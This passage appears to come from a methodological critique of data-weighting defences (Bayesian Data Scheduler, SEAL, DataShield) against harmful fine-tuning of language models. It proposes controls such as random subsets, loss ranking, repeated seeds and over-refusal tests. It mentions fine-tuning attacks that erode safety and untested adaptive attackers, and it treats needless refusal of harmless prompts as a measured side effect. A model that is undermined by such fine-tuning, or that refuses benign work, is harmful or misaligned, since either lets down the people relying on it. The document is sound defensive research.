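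The Bayesian Data Scheduler kept harmful scores low even with unfamiliar attack data and identity-shifting prompts. Hu and colleagues argue that harmful data has a higher loss under a safety-trained model whatever the attacker's strategy, so the scheduler gives it less weight.

Hu and colleagues' own ablation limits this claim. When they removed the safety set, the harmful score was about 78 with either 10% or 30% harmful data. They explain that the model then never learns to be safe, so harmful examples no longer have a consistently high loss. The higher loss therefore depends on the model's safety training as much as on the data, and there is no reason to expect it for kinds of harm that the training does not cover.

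The choice of tasks also makes the claim easier to satisfy. Once the model has learned SST2's two labels, its loss on the label is only 0.69 even if it gives them equal probability. Free text often has a higher loss. Xiao and colleagues' models, for example, averaged more than 1 on RedOrca. The weights could therefore separate labels from paragraphs without detecting harm. A simple test would add a few hundred long, harmless answers, such as recipes, to the SST2 data. If their weights fell along with those of the harmful examples, the selector would be reacting to format.

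AlpacaEval is better evidence for Hu and colleagues' explanation because its benign examples are also free text. Its harmful score was 2.30 in the main results but 1.20 in a second table, for what appears to be the same setting. The two scores may come from separate runs. The plots of the learned weights also support the explanation, although Hu and colleagues say only that "most" benign examples got higher weights and "almost all" harmful ones got lower weights.

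Filtering by loss would make many mistakes even if red-teaming examples strongly tended to have higher losses. Suppose RedOrca's ordinary examples had an average loss of 1.0 and its red-teaming examples an average of 2.0, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. A random red-teaming example would have a higher loss than a random ordinary one 92% of the time. But a developer who dropped the 20% of examples with the highest losses would still keep about 6,300 of the 22,000 red-teaming examples and remove about 6,700 ordinary ones. Publishing the two loss distributions would let readers do this calculation with real numbers.

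None of the tests involved an attacker who chose examples with the weighting in mind. Hu and colleagues cite published attacks designed to get past moderation filters but did not test their method against these attacks.

### Controls to ask for

Each control below removes only one part of a bilevel method. The last column gives the result that would count against the learned weights.

| Control | What it isolates | Result against the weights |
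|---|---|---|
| Random subset with the same number of examples, tokens and steps | The choice of examples | The random subset is equally safe |
| Ranking by loss under a safety-tuned model | The bilevel training | One scoring pass works as well |
| Unweighted mixing at several ratios | The weights, apart from the safety data | Some ratio matches the method |
| Learned weights shuffled among the examples | Which example gets which weight | Shuffling makes no difference |
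| Repeated seeds, including the reference model | Variation between runs | The gain is no larger than the variation |
| Tests with harmless prompts that sound dangerous | Refusal of everything | Safety rises only as much as over-refusal |

Matching the number of tokens matters because some filters remove mostly long answers. Dropping the longest 20% of examples would be a useful extra baseline for DataShield.

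The most important control missing for SEAL is ranking examples by their loss under a safety-tuned model, because SEAL's scores may be little more than these losses. If the original model already refuses reliably, ranking by its loss would also be a useful control and would need no training.

For unweighted mixing, the developer should vary the overall weight on the fine-tuning loss, from full strength down to the total weight that the softmax allows.

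Repeated runs show how large a gain must be to stand out from random variation. If the win rates of identical runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so a 10-point gain is less than two standard deviations. With five runs of each method, the difference between their average win rates has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the same gain is about four standard deviations. Each run should include training a new selector, because selectors from different training runs may rank the data differently.

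The over-refusal test needs the same comparison models as the safety test, because training on refusals without weighting the data might cause as many needless refusals as Hu and colleagues found on XSTest. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 250 safe prompts, which is too few to detect small changes, so a rise from 15% to 21% could easily be chance. Adding several hundred harmless prompts from the customer's field would make the test more precise and show whether the model still helps with the work it was fine-tuned to do.
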